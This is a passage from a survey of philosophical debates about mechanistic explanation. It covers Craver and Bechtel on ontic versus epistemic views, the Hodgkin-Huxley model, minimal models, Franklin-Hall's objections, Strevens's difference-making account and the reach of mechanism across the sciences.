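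This argument from ordinary speech is not strong. An undiscovered explanation could be a true account that nobody has written yet, much as an undiscovered proof is one that nobody has constructed. Craver reports a similar point from Ken Aizawa, that Hempel could count an event as explicable if an argument would make it reasonable to expect, even if nobody ever does. Craver also notes that the German verb *erklären*, which contains the idea of making something clear, lacks the ambiguity. A dispute that depended only on the English word would have little to do with science.

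Craver's other argument does not depend on the word. Suppose Jon tells his students that black holes inside nerve cells produce the action potential. His lecture is well organised, and the students follow it and repeat it correctly in the exam. They feel that they understand the action potential, but they do not. We cannot find the fault by studying the lecture or the students' minds, because the fault is that nerve cells do not work that way.

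Philosophers distinguish *how-possibly* models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from *how-actually* models, which describe the ones that do. For example, emotional stress could have caused stomach ulcers, as doctors once believed, but bacteria cause most of them. A how-possibly model can be detailed and elegant, and can even make good predictions.

Biochemists could not tell from the form of Watson's proposal that it was wrong and that Francis Crick's rival idea of adaptor molecules was roughly right. They had to investigate cells. Craver's usage implies that Crick's model was a how-actually model from the start and did not become one when this evidence arrived, because he makes the distinction depend on how the mechanism actually works. Hempel and Oppenheim had required the premises of an explanation to be true for a similar reason.

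However, a true model does not always explain what it predicts. For example, a brain scanner can detect activity in a region of the brain from changes in the oxygen in its blood. A model that predicts the activity from these changes may be accurate, but it does not explain the activity, because the activity causes the changes. Craver argues more generally that we cannot separate explanations from mere predictions without considering what produces what.

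Craver applied this point to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who proposed in 1989 that we understand something when our brain activates a suitable prototype, a stored pattern that represents things of that kind. Craver imagined a man called Ike who weighs 210 pounds, takes bets for a living, left school early, plays the guitar and idolises the guitarist Johnny Ramone. Someone who knows Ike well thinks of all this at once. Yet only his admiration for Ramone helps to explain why he plays the guitar, and his schooling may help to explain his job. The prototype contains all these facts but does not separate the relevant from the irrelevant. Churchland also postponed the question of how the brain distinguishes causal processes from pseudo-processes, a distinction Salmon had worked on for years.

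These objections are serious for Churchland but much less so for Bechtel, who also requires explanations to be correct. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, a correct model accurately describes the relevant aspects of a mechanism in the world. Bechtel does not accept a list of operations a system might perform as a mechanistic explanation until researchers have localised those operations in working parts. He applies the same standard to computer simulations, whose parts and operations researchers should also be able to discover by traditional experiments.

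### Illari's two constraints

Illari concluded that Craver and Bechtel agreed about nearly everything that matters. She proposed that they stop asking what an explanation *is* and ask what makes one good. She thought a good mechanistic explanation has to satisfy two constraints:

- The ontic constraint is that it describes the entities, activities and organisation that actually produce the phenomenon.
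- The epistemic constraint is that it gives scientists a model they can understand, work with and communicate.

A description can help people understand something without being accurate, and it can pick out the right cause without helping them understand much. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a chariot whose two horses pull in different directions, which helps people think about inner conflict even though the soul contains no horses. A scientist who points at something in a laboratory and says "that thing is doing it" may have identified the right cause but has told colleagues very little.

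Craver holds that the ontic constraint is more fundamental, because a model may lead us to expect a phenomenon without explaining it. Illari replied that Bechtel could make a parallel argument, since someone may identify the cause of a phenomenon without helping anyone understand it. Each argument works only if we already accept its author's view of the main purpose of explanation. She therefore gave neither constraint priority.

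The two failures differ somewhat, though. If Jon gives an accurate lecture that his students cannot follow, he can try again with a better diagram or a better-prepared class, but better teaching cannot fix the lecture about black holes. This supports Craver's view that correctness comes first in judging whether an explanation is right, but it does not show that correctness is the only aim of explaining. Craver never claimed that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mechanisms, which Craver and Illari wrote with James Tabery, lists both correctness and intelligibility among the norms for constitutive explanations.

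In *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation, epistemically* (2015), Van Eck argued for the opposite priority. He held that researchers must discover what role each part of a mechanism plays before they can describe or understand the mechanism, and he regarded this as an epistemic requirement. This is plausible as an account of research, but what scientists have to discover first need not be what makes their explanation correct. Kitcher's argument from how people learn about causes had a similar gap.

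Illari also warned that we often cannot tell which constraint a feature of a model serves. The colours in a diagram of protein synthesis are clearly there for the reader, but a theory's simplicity and unity may reflect the world or only our preferences. Those preferences change as scientists learn more. Gravity acting at a distance once seemed impossible, and physicists now describe the equations of quantum mechanics as elegant.

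### How much of the dispute is verbal

Eric Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem* (2025), argued that the two sides mostly use different words for the same distinctions. He separated mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and mechanistic explanations, which he defined as scientifically appropriate answers to why-questions that refer to mechanisms. The table applies his terms and Craver's to the crash.

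| In the example | Craver's term | Hochstein's term |
|---|---|---|
| The cut brake line, the loss of brake fluid and the failure of the brakes | Explanation in the ontic mode | Mechanism |
| A diagram of the damaged brakes | Explanation in the textual mode | Representation of a mechanism |
| An investigator's answer to the question why the car crashed | Explanation in the communicative mode | Mechanistic explanation |

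Craver distinguishes all three rows, though his critics accuse him of confusing the first with the third. The ontic view doesn't require anyone to call a brake line an explanation. In 2002 Glennan defended Salmon's ontic conception while defining explanations as "descriptions of features of a mind-independent reality", a definition Bechtel could accept with little change.

Hochstein is right about most of the dispute. If we replace "explanation" with his three terms, Craver and Bechtel both hold that mechanisms exist without us, that people use representations to answer questions about them, and that a correct answer has to describe the mechanism accurately. Wright's complaint that brake lines do not explain anything then becomes advice about how to use the word "explain". Bokulich's claim is harder to resolve by changing terms, because it concerns what we are trying to explain.

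### Where a mechanism ends

The question of whether the world or our interests fix a mechanism's boundaries does not depend on how we use the word "explanation". Craver wrote that explanations in the ontic sense consist of "all and only the relevant features of the mechanism". This assumes that there is a definite set of such features.

Nature provides some boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell or the divisions in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, but mechanisms often cross them. A synapse includes parts of two cells and the gap between them. The mechanism that keeps the earth warm includes the sun, about 150 million kilometres away, but not the much closer moon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanisms do not necessarily come "pre-packaged" in nature, and what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the phenomenon.

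People choose which phenomenon to explain, and a different choice can give a mechanism different boundaries. Once they have chosen, though, what is relevant to the phenomenon does not depend on them. We can explain why the earth is warm enough for life by citing sunlight and greenhouse gases, and leave out power stations. Without those gases, the average temperature at the earth's surface would be about −18 degrees Celsius instead of about 15. But to explain why the earth has warmed since the nineteenth century, we have to include power stations, because they have added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

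This combination is a form of *perspectival realism*, the view that scientists describe the world from a standpoint that depends partly on their interests, but that the world determines whether their descriptions are true. Even Craver, the leading defender of the ontic conception, argued in 2009 that convention partly determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and in 2013 he defended a perspectival view of functions and mechanisms.

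Bokulich could say that this makes the phenomenon partly a product of how scientists represent it. Experiments on mice lacking NMDA receptors in much of the hippocampus seem to support her, since researchers had to redescribe the phenomenon that the receptors help to explain. But they revised their description because of how the mice behaved. The example shows that scientists need a description to start from and that experiments can correct it.

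Our interests may still matter after we have chosen a phenomenon and described it precisely. Suppose the car left a wet road at a sharp bend while travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. The cut brake line, the speed, the rain, the bend and gravity may all have made a difference. A detective will treat the brake line as part of the mechanism and the bend as a background condition, while a road engineer may be more interested in the bend. The theories of constitutive relevance do not settle such cases, since it is similarly difficult to use them to exclude gravity from the mechanism of a bicycle.

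A realist can reply that it matters little whether we call the bend in the road a part of the mechanism or a condition. If a straighter road would have prevented the crash, that is true either way. This is a good defence of realism about causes, but it weakens Craver's claim that explanations in the ontic sense "just are". The causes of the crash do not depend on anyone's interests, but the detective and the road engineer could agree about all of them and still select different ones as *the* mechanism because their interests differ.

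## How much detail an explanation needs, 2002 to the present

Once the detective has identified the cut brake line, he must decide how much detail to give. He could report the depth of the cut, the make of the hose and the path of each drop of escaping fluid, or say only that the brakes lost pressure. The shorter description leaves out a lot, but it also fits other crashes, including those caused by a worn hose.

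Glennan ended his 2002 paper by arguing that mechanistic explanations can unify systems that work alike. For example, a toilet cistern, a cattle trough and the carburettor of an old car all use a float and a valve to stop filling, so someone who understands one can understand the others.

This unity differs from Kitcher's, which comes from shared forms of argument. A weight bouncing on a spring and an electric charge oscillating in a circuit obey equations of the same form, so one of Kitcher's patterns might cover both. Glennan would not count them as one type of mechanism, because the circuit contains a coil and a capacitor and no spring. Kitcher also holds that a derivation explains because it belongs to the best unified system, whereas on Glennan's account the float would explain why a cistern stops filling even if the world contained only one cistern.

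But unity of either kind requires leaving out detail. A description that covers both the cistern and the carburettor cannot mention water or petrol. If we omit such details only for convenience, the fullest account of a particular cistern explains it best. If omitting them improves the explanation, mechanists have to say why, and generality starts to look like part of what makes an explanation good. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with mathematical models of the brain.

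### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a test for such models. A model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if:

- its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon;
- the mathematical dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

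They called this the model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) requirement. One of their test cases was a model of how people coordinate their hands. Someone who wags both index fingers in parallel, left together and then right together, will switch abruptly to mirror-image movements on speeding up. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with the equation

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

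Here φ measures how far the fingers are out of step, with 0 degrees for mirror-image movement and 180 for parallel movement. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Mirror-image movement is always stable, but parallel movement is stable only while b/a is more than 1/4, so the model predicts the switch. However, none of its symbols stands for a muscle or a part of the brain, so under the mapping requirement the model describes the switch precisely but doesn't explain it.

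James Woodward and Michael Rescorla objected that mechanists who reason like this must also reject everyday explanations that cite the ideal gas law. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2024), answered with Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the gas law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the balloon's expansion to the heating. But the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, since it only states more exactly that they do. Similarly, a model may describe perception as a calculation that follows Bayes's theorem. It can help explain why John sees a green circle by citing the light on his retina and his past experience, but it does not explain how his visual system comes to follow the theorem.

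This is a good answer, and it also softens the verdict on the finger model. The increase in speed explains why someone's fingers switched, and the equation expresses how the switch depends on speed. But the equation doesn't give a constitutive explanation, because it doesn't describe what happens in the nervous system to make parallel movement unstable.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

The most disputed case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to take an electrode. They held the voltage across its membrane at a series of fixed values, measured the current at each, and worked out how much of it was due to sodium and how much to potassium. The total current through a patch of membrane is

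I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − E_K) + G_Na m³h(V − E_Na) + G_L(V − E_L)

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| C dV/dt | The current that changes the charge stored on the membrane. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and V is the voltage across it. |
| G_K n⁴(V − E_K) | The potassium current. G_K is the greatest conductance (ease of flow) the membrane can have for potassium, n⁴ is the fraction of it in use, and E_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to flow. |
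| G_Na m³h(V − E_Na) | The sodium current, with m³h as the fraction of the conductance in use. |
| G_L(V − E_L) | A small leak of chloride and other ions. |

The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with time. For n, the rule is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend on the voltage. The rules for m and h have the same form with different values of α and β. Because n enters as a fourth power, the potassium conductance starts slowly. When n is 0.5, only one sixteenth of it is in use.

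Together the equations produce an impulse as follows:

1. A small rise in voltage increases m quickly, and sodium flows in.
2. The sodium raises the voltage further, which increases m again, so the voltage shoots up.
3. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium out.
4. The loss of potassium brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley used measurements taken at fixed voltages to calculate that an impulse should travel along the nerve fibre at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2 metres per second.

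Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, used this model to show how equations can be useful without explaining. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the powers of n and m, and the formulas for α and β, because they fitted the data. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power would have fitted the potassium currents slightly better but was not worth the extra complication. They pictured potassium crossing the membrane at a given place only when four charged particles are in position there, with n as the probability that any one particle is in position. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, and that quite different equations would probably have worked as well. Craver concluded that the equations alone summarise how the conductances change but do not show why. Neurobiologists supplied the explanation in the decades after the model was published,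 when they discovered the channels through which the ions flow and how these open and close.

Arnon Levy disagreed in a 2014 paper, arguing that Hodgkin and Huxley had left the molecules out on purpose. A stretch of nerve fibre contains an enormous number of channels, each opening and closing abruptly, and the smooth conductances in the equations are their combined effect. On Levy's reading, the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the result of many small events, whatever those events are like individually, much as physicists derive a gas's pressure from the average motion of its molecules. Marcel Weber had argued in 2008 that the physical laws in the model, such as those that govern the flow of charge, are already explanatory.

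Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates the question of why the voltage rises and then falls from the question of why the conductances change as they do. The equation for the current gives a substantial answer to the first, because its terms stand for real flows of ions. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had shown in 1949 that the impulse has a lower peak when there is less sodium outside the cell. The 1952 model does not answer the second question, and later discoveries show how little one could learn about it from the equations alone. The potassium channel has four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, which fits the n⁴ in the equation. The sodium channel also has four similar sections, although the equation has m³h.

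Craver's verdict is therefore right about the rules for n, m and h, but too harsh if it applies to the whole model as Hodgkin and Huxley interpreted it. Siegel and Craver come close to accepting this when they write that a model that represents a mechanism's organisation counts as a genuine constitutive explanation even if it leaves out details about the parts.

### Three cases for leaving detail out

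Other critics went further than Levy, arguing that some models explain *because* they leave out the details of a mechanism, and would explain less with those details included.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made this case in 2014 for what they called minimal models. One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles move at the same speed along the lines of a triangular grid and change direction by simple rules when they meet. Real molecules are nothing like these particles, but averaged over many particles, the model reproduces the way fluids flow. In a slow, steady stream between two walls, for instance, the fluid moves fastest in the middle, and halfway from there to either wall it moves at three-quarters of that speed. Water, oil and honey all flow this way, though their molecules are very different.

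The model shares three features with real fluids. Its particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and the grid is symmetrical enough that the large-scale flow favours no direction. Batterman and Rice argued that these shared features are not enough to explain the flow, because they leave open why nothing else about the molecules matters. Physicists answer this question with techniques such as renormalisation, which repeatedly averages over small-scale differences to see which disappear at larger scales. In Batterman and Rice's view, the model is explanatory because these techniques show that the other details are irrelevant.

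Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, found the same kind of explanation in research on nerve cells. Some cells begin to fire very slowly when a steady input passes a threshold, and fire faster as the input increases. These cells can have different sets of ion channels. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of many of them to one simple equation, and the reduction shows why the differences between the channels do not affect this behaviour. Ross argued that Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate this explanation.

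In 2010 Philippe Huneman described topological explanations, which appeal to the pattern of connections in a system. For example, an ecological network might have 101 species, with one linked to each of the other hundred and no other links. If a species dies out at random, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the rest will remain connected. If the central species dies out, no links remain. Real food webs are less extreme, but in many of them a few species have a large share of the links. In 2001 Ricard Solé and José Montoya simulated extinctions in three real food webs and found that the webs withstood random losses well but could collapse when the best-connected species were removed first. The explanation is the same whether the links connect insects to plants or fish to plankton. According to Hochstein, Huneman thought that adding details about the underlying mechanisms removes this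 explanatory content.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, discussed calculations that many different neural circuits perform, such as normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by a constant plus the total input to a group of cells. Suppose the constant is 1 and the group is two cells with inputs of 10 and 30. Their responses are 10/41 and 30/41, or about 0.24 and 0.73. If the light becomes twice as strong, the inputs are 20 and 60, and the responses are 20/81 and 60/81, or about 0.25 and 0.74. The cells still signal that one input is three times the other, although the total input has doubled.

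Neuroscientists have found normalisation in the fly's sense of smell and in mammalian vision, and different circuits seem to achieve it in different ways. Chirimuuta argued that efficient coding explains why it is so common. Nerve cells can fire only so fast, and without normalisation much of what neighbouring cells signal would be redundant. She explains normalisation by what it is good for, without dividing any circuit into parts. Kitcher had argued similarly that the chemistry of chromosomes adds nothing to the explanation of independent assortment.

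### More relevant detail

Chirimuuta took Kaplan and Craver to be committed to the view that more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mechanisms, which Craver co-wrote, calls this a caricature. The critics had some grounds for it, though, since Kaplan had written in 2011 that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Craver was more guarded, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

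This reply still suggests that an omission is a concession to human limits. Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer in 2020. They held that adding *relevant* detail improves an explanation, but that adding detail does not always do so. What is relevant depends on the phenomenon, which they specified as a contrast. The colour of a balloon, for example, is irrelevant to why it popped rather than merely stretching. They called an account *Salmon-complete* if it describes all the parts, properties, activities and organisational features that are relevant to the contrast, and nothing else. Such an account is a standard for measuring how much a model leaves out. Nobody has to produce one, and a model that falls short can still explain. Craver and Kaplan also accepted that an abstract model may be easier to grasp and apply to more cases, but they did not count these advantages as explanatory virtues.

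The food webs fit this reply well. Species are the components and the links between them are the organisation, so a model of the network meets the mapping requirement. How a pike catches a perch is irrelevant to why the web survives most extinctions, so a Salmon-complete account would leave it out.

Efficient coding is harder to accommodate. The details of a fly's olfactory circuit are relevant to how it normalises its inputs, and a model without them is incomplete. They are irrelevant to why so many circuits normalise, because they vary from one circuit to the next. The reply can account for this difference, but the answer to the second question is an advantage of normalising, which is not part of any circuit. Hochstein reports that Craver and Kaplan treated efficient-coding models as abstract mechanistic explanations with limited explanatory power. It would have been better to call the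 explanation etiological. If normalisation is useful, natural selection or learning could have favoured circuits that perform it. Without such a history, its usefulness would not explain why the circuits exist.

The fluid model is the most difficult case. Craver and Kaplan can say that conservation of momentum is a relevant feature of water and that the model represents it. But Batterman and Rice want to know why its other features are irrelevant, and a complete list of the relevant ones does not answer that. On Craver and Kaplan's theory, one needs the answer to draw up the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether minimal models are compatible with the mapping requirement.

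Hochstein also objects that, even if only relevant detail counts, the models neuroscientists regard as explanatory may not contain it. Craver and Kaplan can reply that scientists are sometimes wrong about which of their models explain. But mechanists had presented their theory as more faithful to scientific practice than Hempel's, so they cannot make this reply often.

### Which causes, which parts, which level

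Mechanists who now say that an explanation should include the relevant details must specify which details those are. Franklin-Hall had already argued, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), that they have no adequate account of this. She described four models of why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter when other cells expose it to neurotransmitter. All four accurately describe organised parts that change in regular ways, but only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation.

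| Model | Description | What seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Receptors bind neurotransmitter, channels open, and ions flow in | Nothing |
| Vibration | The membrane vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds; calcium later enters the far end of the cell | The vibration is a side effect, not a cause |
| Quarters | The cell consists of four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next | The parts are arbitrary |
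| Atoms | Atoms move and interact in accordance with physical laws | The description is too fine |

Mechanists need an account of causation to exclude the vibration. They can borrow Woodward's, which Franklin-Hall thought might be the right choice, but then they have not supplied the account themselves. Machamer and Bogen relied on activities instead. Without a general account of activities, they could object to the vibration model only by saying that scientists do not regard vibrating as an activity that releases neurotransmitter.

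Excluding quarters of a nerve cell is harder. Craver required good parts to be detectable in several independent ways, open to manipulation, physiologically plausible and stable in their properties. Instruments can detect the properties of a quarter of a cell as well as those of a channel, experimenters can manipulate it, and it exists in healthy animals. It also has some stable properties, so requiring stability alone doesn't exclude it. Requiring the *most* stable parts would favour basic physical particles over proteins, many of which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also tried a middle course, requiring a part's relevant properties to be at least as stable as the behaviour they explain. A quarter of a cell meets this requirement too, because it keeps its ability to pass on a signal for as long as the whole cell does.

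Dividing the cell into quarters also passes the test of mutual manipulability. Stimulating one quarter can make the cell release neurotransmitter, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes the state of each quarter. The newer idea that components lie causally between a mechanism's input and output does not rule out the quarters either, because every quarter lies between them. Mechanists could accept whatever parts biologists use, but Franklin-Hall objected that this would only report how scientists explain things, without showing why they are right to explain them that way.

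Simon's idea of near decomposability is a better reply than any of these. The parts of a channel protein are bound much more strongly to each other than to their surroundings. An imaginary line across a nerve cell separates nothing, since ions move across it as freely as they do on either side. This gives mechanists a principled objection to dividing the cell into quarters, but not to dividing it into atoms, which hold together more strongly than any protein.

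Many mechanists hold that an explanation should describe a mechanism's immediate components, one level below the phenomenon, and leave the components of those components to other explanations. Franklin-Hall pointed out that identifying the immediate components requires knowing what counts as a component. She also asked why the description should stop there. Mechanists criticise models that treat a system as a black box and say that looking inside makes them more explanatory. Looking inside each part, and then inside its parts, would then seem to explain even more. Mechanists could answer that people cannot take in so much detail, but then the account in terms of atoms would still be the best explanation, even though nobody could use it.

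Franklin-Hall did not think these problems refuted the mechanists' approach. She thought the mechanists had named the right distinctions without explaining them, because they had remained "too close to science to say anything surprising about it." This is a little unfair to the work on constitutive relevance, which is at least an attempt to distinguish components from mere correlates. But that work leaves open how finely to describe the components, and the notion of Salmon completeness presupposes an answer.

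### Removing detail until only difference-makers remain

Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008) contains the most developed answer to Franklin-Hall's question about where to stop. In an earlier paper Strevens had proposed to unify the causal and unificationist accounts "causally", and his method begins with something like Salmon's network of causes. It can be set to work on the pool shot with which Hitchcock had embarrassed Salmon:

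1. Describe the causal process that led to the event in enough detail for the description to entail that the event occurred. Here the description includes the cue ball's momentum of 0.34 kg m/s, the blue chalk on it and the slight pull of the moon.
2. Delete anything that the description can lose while still entailing the event. The chalk and the moon drop out.
3. Make what is left as unspecific as possible, as long as it still entails the event. If any momentum between 0.2 and 0.5 kg m/s would have sunk the eight ball, replace the exact figure with that range.

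The details that remain made a difference to the event, and for Strevens only difference-makers belong in the explanation. The entailment resembles Hempel's, but it has to follow the causal process from cause to effect, so a flagpole's shadow can't explain the flagpole. The final description is also general, because it fits many other shots. Strevens thus gets the kind of generality that Kitcher valued without making causes depend on it.

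Strevens's view gives mechanists a reason to leave out atomic detail. The exact position of each atom in a nerve cell makes no difference to whether the cell releases neurotransmitter, so including the positions would make the explanation worse for any audience. Strevens did not need to assume that nature comes in levels to reach this result. He could also explain why scientists use models they know to be false. For example, the simplest derivation of the gas law assumes that molecules never collide with one another. On his view, the assumption is a way of stating that such collisions make no difference to the law.

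The same idea applies to the particles on the grid in Batterman and Rice's fluid model, whose unrealistic features mark what does not matter. Batterman and Rice rejected this reading because they thought it again explains the flow by what the model and the fluid have in common. Strevens has a reasonable answer, since his procedure requires checking at each step that a detail can be removed. In practice, though, nobody can start from a full description of the molecules in a stream of water and delete one fact at a time, so physicists need renormalisation or something like it to check which details can be removed.

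The procedure needs a limit, because one can always make a description less specific by adding alternatives. "Either the cue ball had enough momentum or someone tilted the table" also entails that the eight ball went in. Strevens therefore required an explanation to be *cohesive*, which means roughly that all the situations it covers involve the same kind of causal process. His account relies heavily on this requirement, but it is hard to say when two processes are similar enough. The procedure also does not settle how to divide a system into parts, since the same difference-making facts might be stated in more than one vocabulary. Franklin-Hall has developed a rival, the causal economy account, on which the best explanation cites the causes that do most to make an event secure with the least detail.

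Strevens's cohesion requirement also separates his account from Kitcher's. Strevens's procedure would remove the chemistry from the explanation of independent assortment, as Kitcher wanted, if the chemistry made no difference to how the chromosomes separated. But Kitcher's class of processes that separate pairs also includes sorting gloves by coin toss, which is a different kind of causal process from cell division. A cohesive explanation would therefore have to mention chromosomes, or at least something that behaves physically as they do.

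## How far mechanistic explanation reaches, 2010 to 2026

In a 2017 book, Glennan wrote that "most or all the phenomena found in nature depend on mechanisms" and that the chief business of science is to build models of such phenomena (both quoted by Psillos and Ioannidis). The early new mechanists had mostly discussed cells and brains. Whether their account also covers physics, politics and whole organisms depends on how much they require of a mechanism.

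### The minimal definition and six theses

In 2012, Illari and Williamson proposed an early version of the minimal definition that was meant to suit every science, and Glennan later adopted a close variant. Their definition requires only that a mechanism have entities whose organised activities are responsible for a phenomenon. The words "responsible for" cover both of Salmon's aspects of explanation, since parts can be responsible for a phenomenon by causing it or by constituting it.

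In 2022 Glennan, Illari and Erik Weber defended this definition as the first of six theses they regarded as the main results of thirty years of work.

| Subject | Thesis | What one accepts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The minimal definition is the most fruitful one. | Mechanisms need not be regular or have a purpose. The nature of causation stays open. |
| Models | Scientists can discover, describe and explain mechanisms only through models, which are always partial and idealised. | No single model of a mechanism is best for every purpose. |
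| Ubiquity | Mechanistic explanations occur throughout the empirical sciences. | Gases and governments can be mechanisms too. |
| Pluralism | Not all scientific explanations are mechanistic. | Some good explanations do not describe any parts. |
| Discovery | Different kinds of mechanism call for different methods of discovery. | Decomposition and mutual manipulability are tools, and either may fail in a particular case. |
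| Fruitfulness | Work on mechanisms can help with problems in science, technology and policy. | Philosophers should be able to point to uses outside philosophy. |

Glennan, Illari and Weber supported the ubiquity thesis with the kinetic theory of gases. Gas molecules can swap places without changing the pressure, so a gas seems to lack the organisation of a heart. They argued that random motion is a kind of organisation, because the pressure depends on it. The formula P = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V contains a 3 because the molecules move equally in all three dimensions. If they all flew back and forth between one pair of walls, the pressure on those walls would be three times as high, and there would be no pressure on the other four.

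This shows that the pressure depends on how the molecules move, but it uses the word "organisation" more broadly than usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mechanisms, which Illari also helped to write, contrasts organised systems with aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of their parts. The pressure of a gas is close to such a sum.

Their example from political science fits the definition more easily. Democracies do not fight wars with one another, although they are about as prone to war overall as other states. Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett explained both facts in 1993. A democratic leader needs broad support for a war, so a democracy takes a long time to prepare for one. When two democracies quarrel, both prepare slowly, so diplomats have time to find a settlement. The entities are leaders, diplomats and citizens, and their activities include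 persuading, mobilising and negotiating.

Glennan, Illari and Weber used the example of homing pigeons to argue that some explanations are not mechanistic. Pigeons can usually find their way home on sunny days because they have a solar compass, and animals with a solar compass can usually do this. Biologists tested whether pigeons have a solar compass by keeping them in a windowless room where the lights came on at midnight and went off at noon, which set their internal clocks six hours fast. When released on a sunny day, the birds flew off 90 degrees to the left of the correct course, as expected, since the sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour. On cloudy days the treatment had no effect, because the pigeons then use a magnetic compass.

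The explanation identifies what the pigeons' homing depends on but does not describe the parts of the compass. Its second premise is doubtful because a compass shows which way is north, but a bird in an unfamiliar place also has to know which direction home is in. Biologists still disagree about how pigeons do this. Even so, the example shows that although homing surely depends on a mechanism, we can explain why the birds in the experiment flew the wrong way without describing it.

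They relied mainly on the debate about evidence in medicine to support the fruitfulness thesis. More recently, some authors have used decomposition and localisation to explain artificial neural networks. They divide a network's calculation into steps, look for the units that carry out each step, and test their answer by switching those units off.

### The charge of triviality

Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argued in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that mechanistic explanation requires dividing a system into operations and assigning these to parts, and that some explanations in neuroscience do neither. On their view, the new mechanists must either stretch their account to cover these explanations or accept them as counterexamples.

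One example is the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz analysed the connections among 282 of its nerve cells. Most connections are between cells that share neighbours, but enough are long-distance that the shortest path between two cells averages fewer than three steps. These short paths help to explain how quickly signals can spread through the worm, but they are a property of the whole pattern of connections, not of any particular cell.

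A mechanist can answer that the cells are the parts and the connections are their organisation. Michael Silberstein replied, in a 2021 paper that Hochstein quotes, that giving up localisation and decomposition would make the new mechanism "too broad, non-unique or downright trivial". Nothing would then distinguish mechanistic explanations from other causal ones.

Hochstein defends the mechanists by pointing out that localisation and decomposition are ways of studying mechanisms, not features of mechanisms. A part may be spread across a system, or do different things in different contexts. The new mechanists also never claimed that one could predict what a whole will do by studying its parts in isolation. This defence answers the charge that brains are not mechanisms, but it makes the charge that the concept is too broad more pressing, because it is harder to say what would not count as a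 mechanism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with a list of things that are not mechanisms:

- objects that are not doing anything;
- correlations;
- sequences in time, such as Wednesday following Tuesday;
- arrangements in space, such as a jigsaw puzzle;
- inferences, reasons and mathematical proofs;
- the symmetries of physics;
- fundamental laws and fundamental causal relations;
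- logical and mathematical necessities;
- classifications, such as the periodic table.

The list shows that the word "mechanism" does not apply to everything, but Silberstein's complaint was about causal systems, and almost nothing on the list is a causal system. Seventeenth-century mechanists excluded more. As Psillos and Ioannidis point out, Robert Boyle's mechanical philosophy got its content by rejecting explanations that his contemporaries actually gave, such as that snow dazzles the eyes because it contains a real quality of whiteness. Excluding jigsaw puzzles does not rule out any explanation that anyone has given of, for example, cell division.

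Mechanists have two better answers. The first is that a claim can be very general without being trivial. For example, biologists had to discover that all known organisms consist of one or more cells. The second is that "mechanistic" can still distinguish between explanations, even if nearly every causal system is a mechanism. The account of the pigeons' compass is not mechanistic, but it would become so if biologists added how the eye, the brain and the internal clock work together. However, the second answer implies that a neuroscientist learns very little from being told that the brain is a mechanism, so the content of the theory has to come from its standards for explanations.

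Of the items on the list, only fundamental laws mark a limit within causal explanation. In *The Scope of New Mechanism*, Nielsen argues that mechanists cannot account for explanations in physics that rely on fields. She discusses Snell's law, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a boundary between two materials. For example, a beam that meets glass at 30 degrees from the perpendicular continues at about 19.5 degrees. Craver and Kaplan hold that the law predicts this without explaining why light bends. Nielsen objects that we can use the law to control light, and that the law is part of a wider theory of electromagnetism.

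In his lectures, Richard Feynman also explained this bending of light by parts. The incoming light shakes the electrons in the glass, which give off waves of their own. These waves combine with the original to produce one whose crests advance more slowly, which makes the beam bend. But Feynman took for granted the laws for how fields push electrons and how moving electrons create fields, and physicists know of no parts that explain these laws. Glennan has accepted since 1996 that there are no mechanisms beneath laws of this kind. Mechanistic explanation can therefore cover much of physics, but not the laws on which the rest depends.

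### Pathways and cascades

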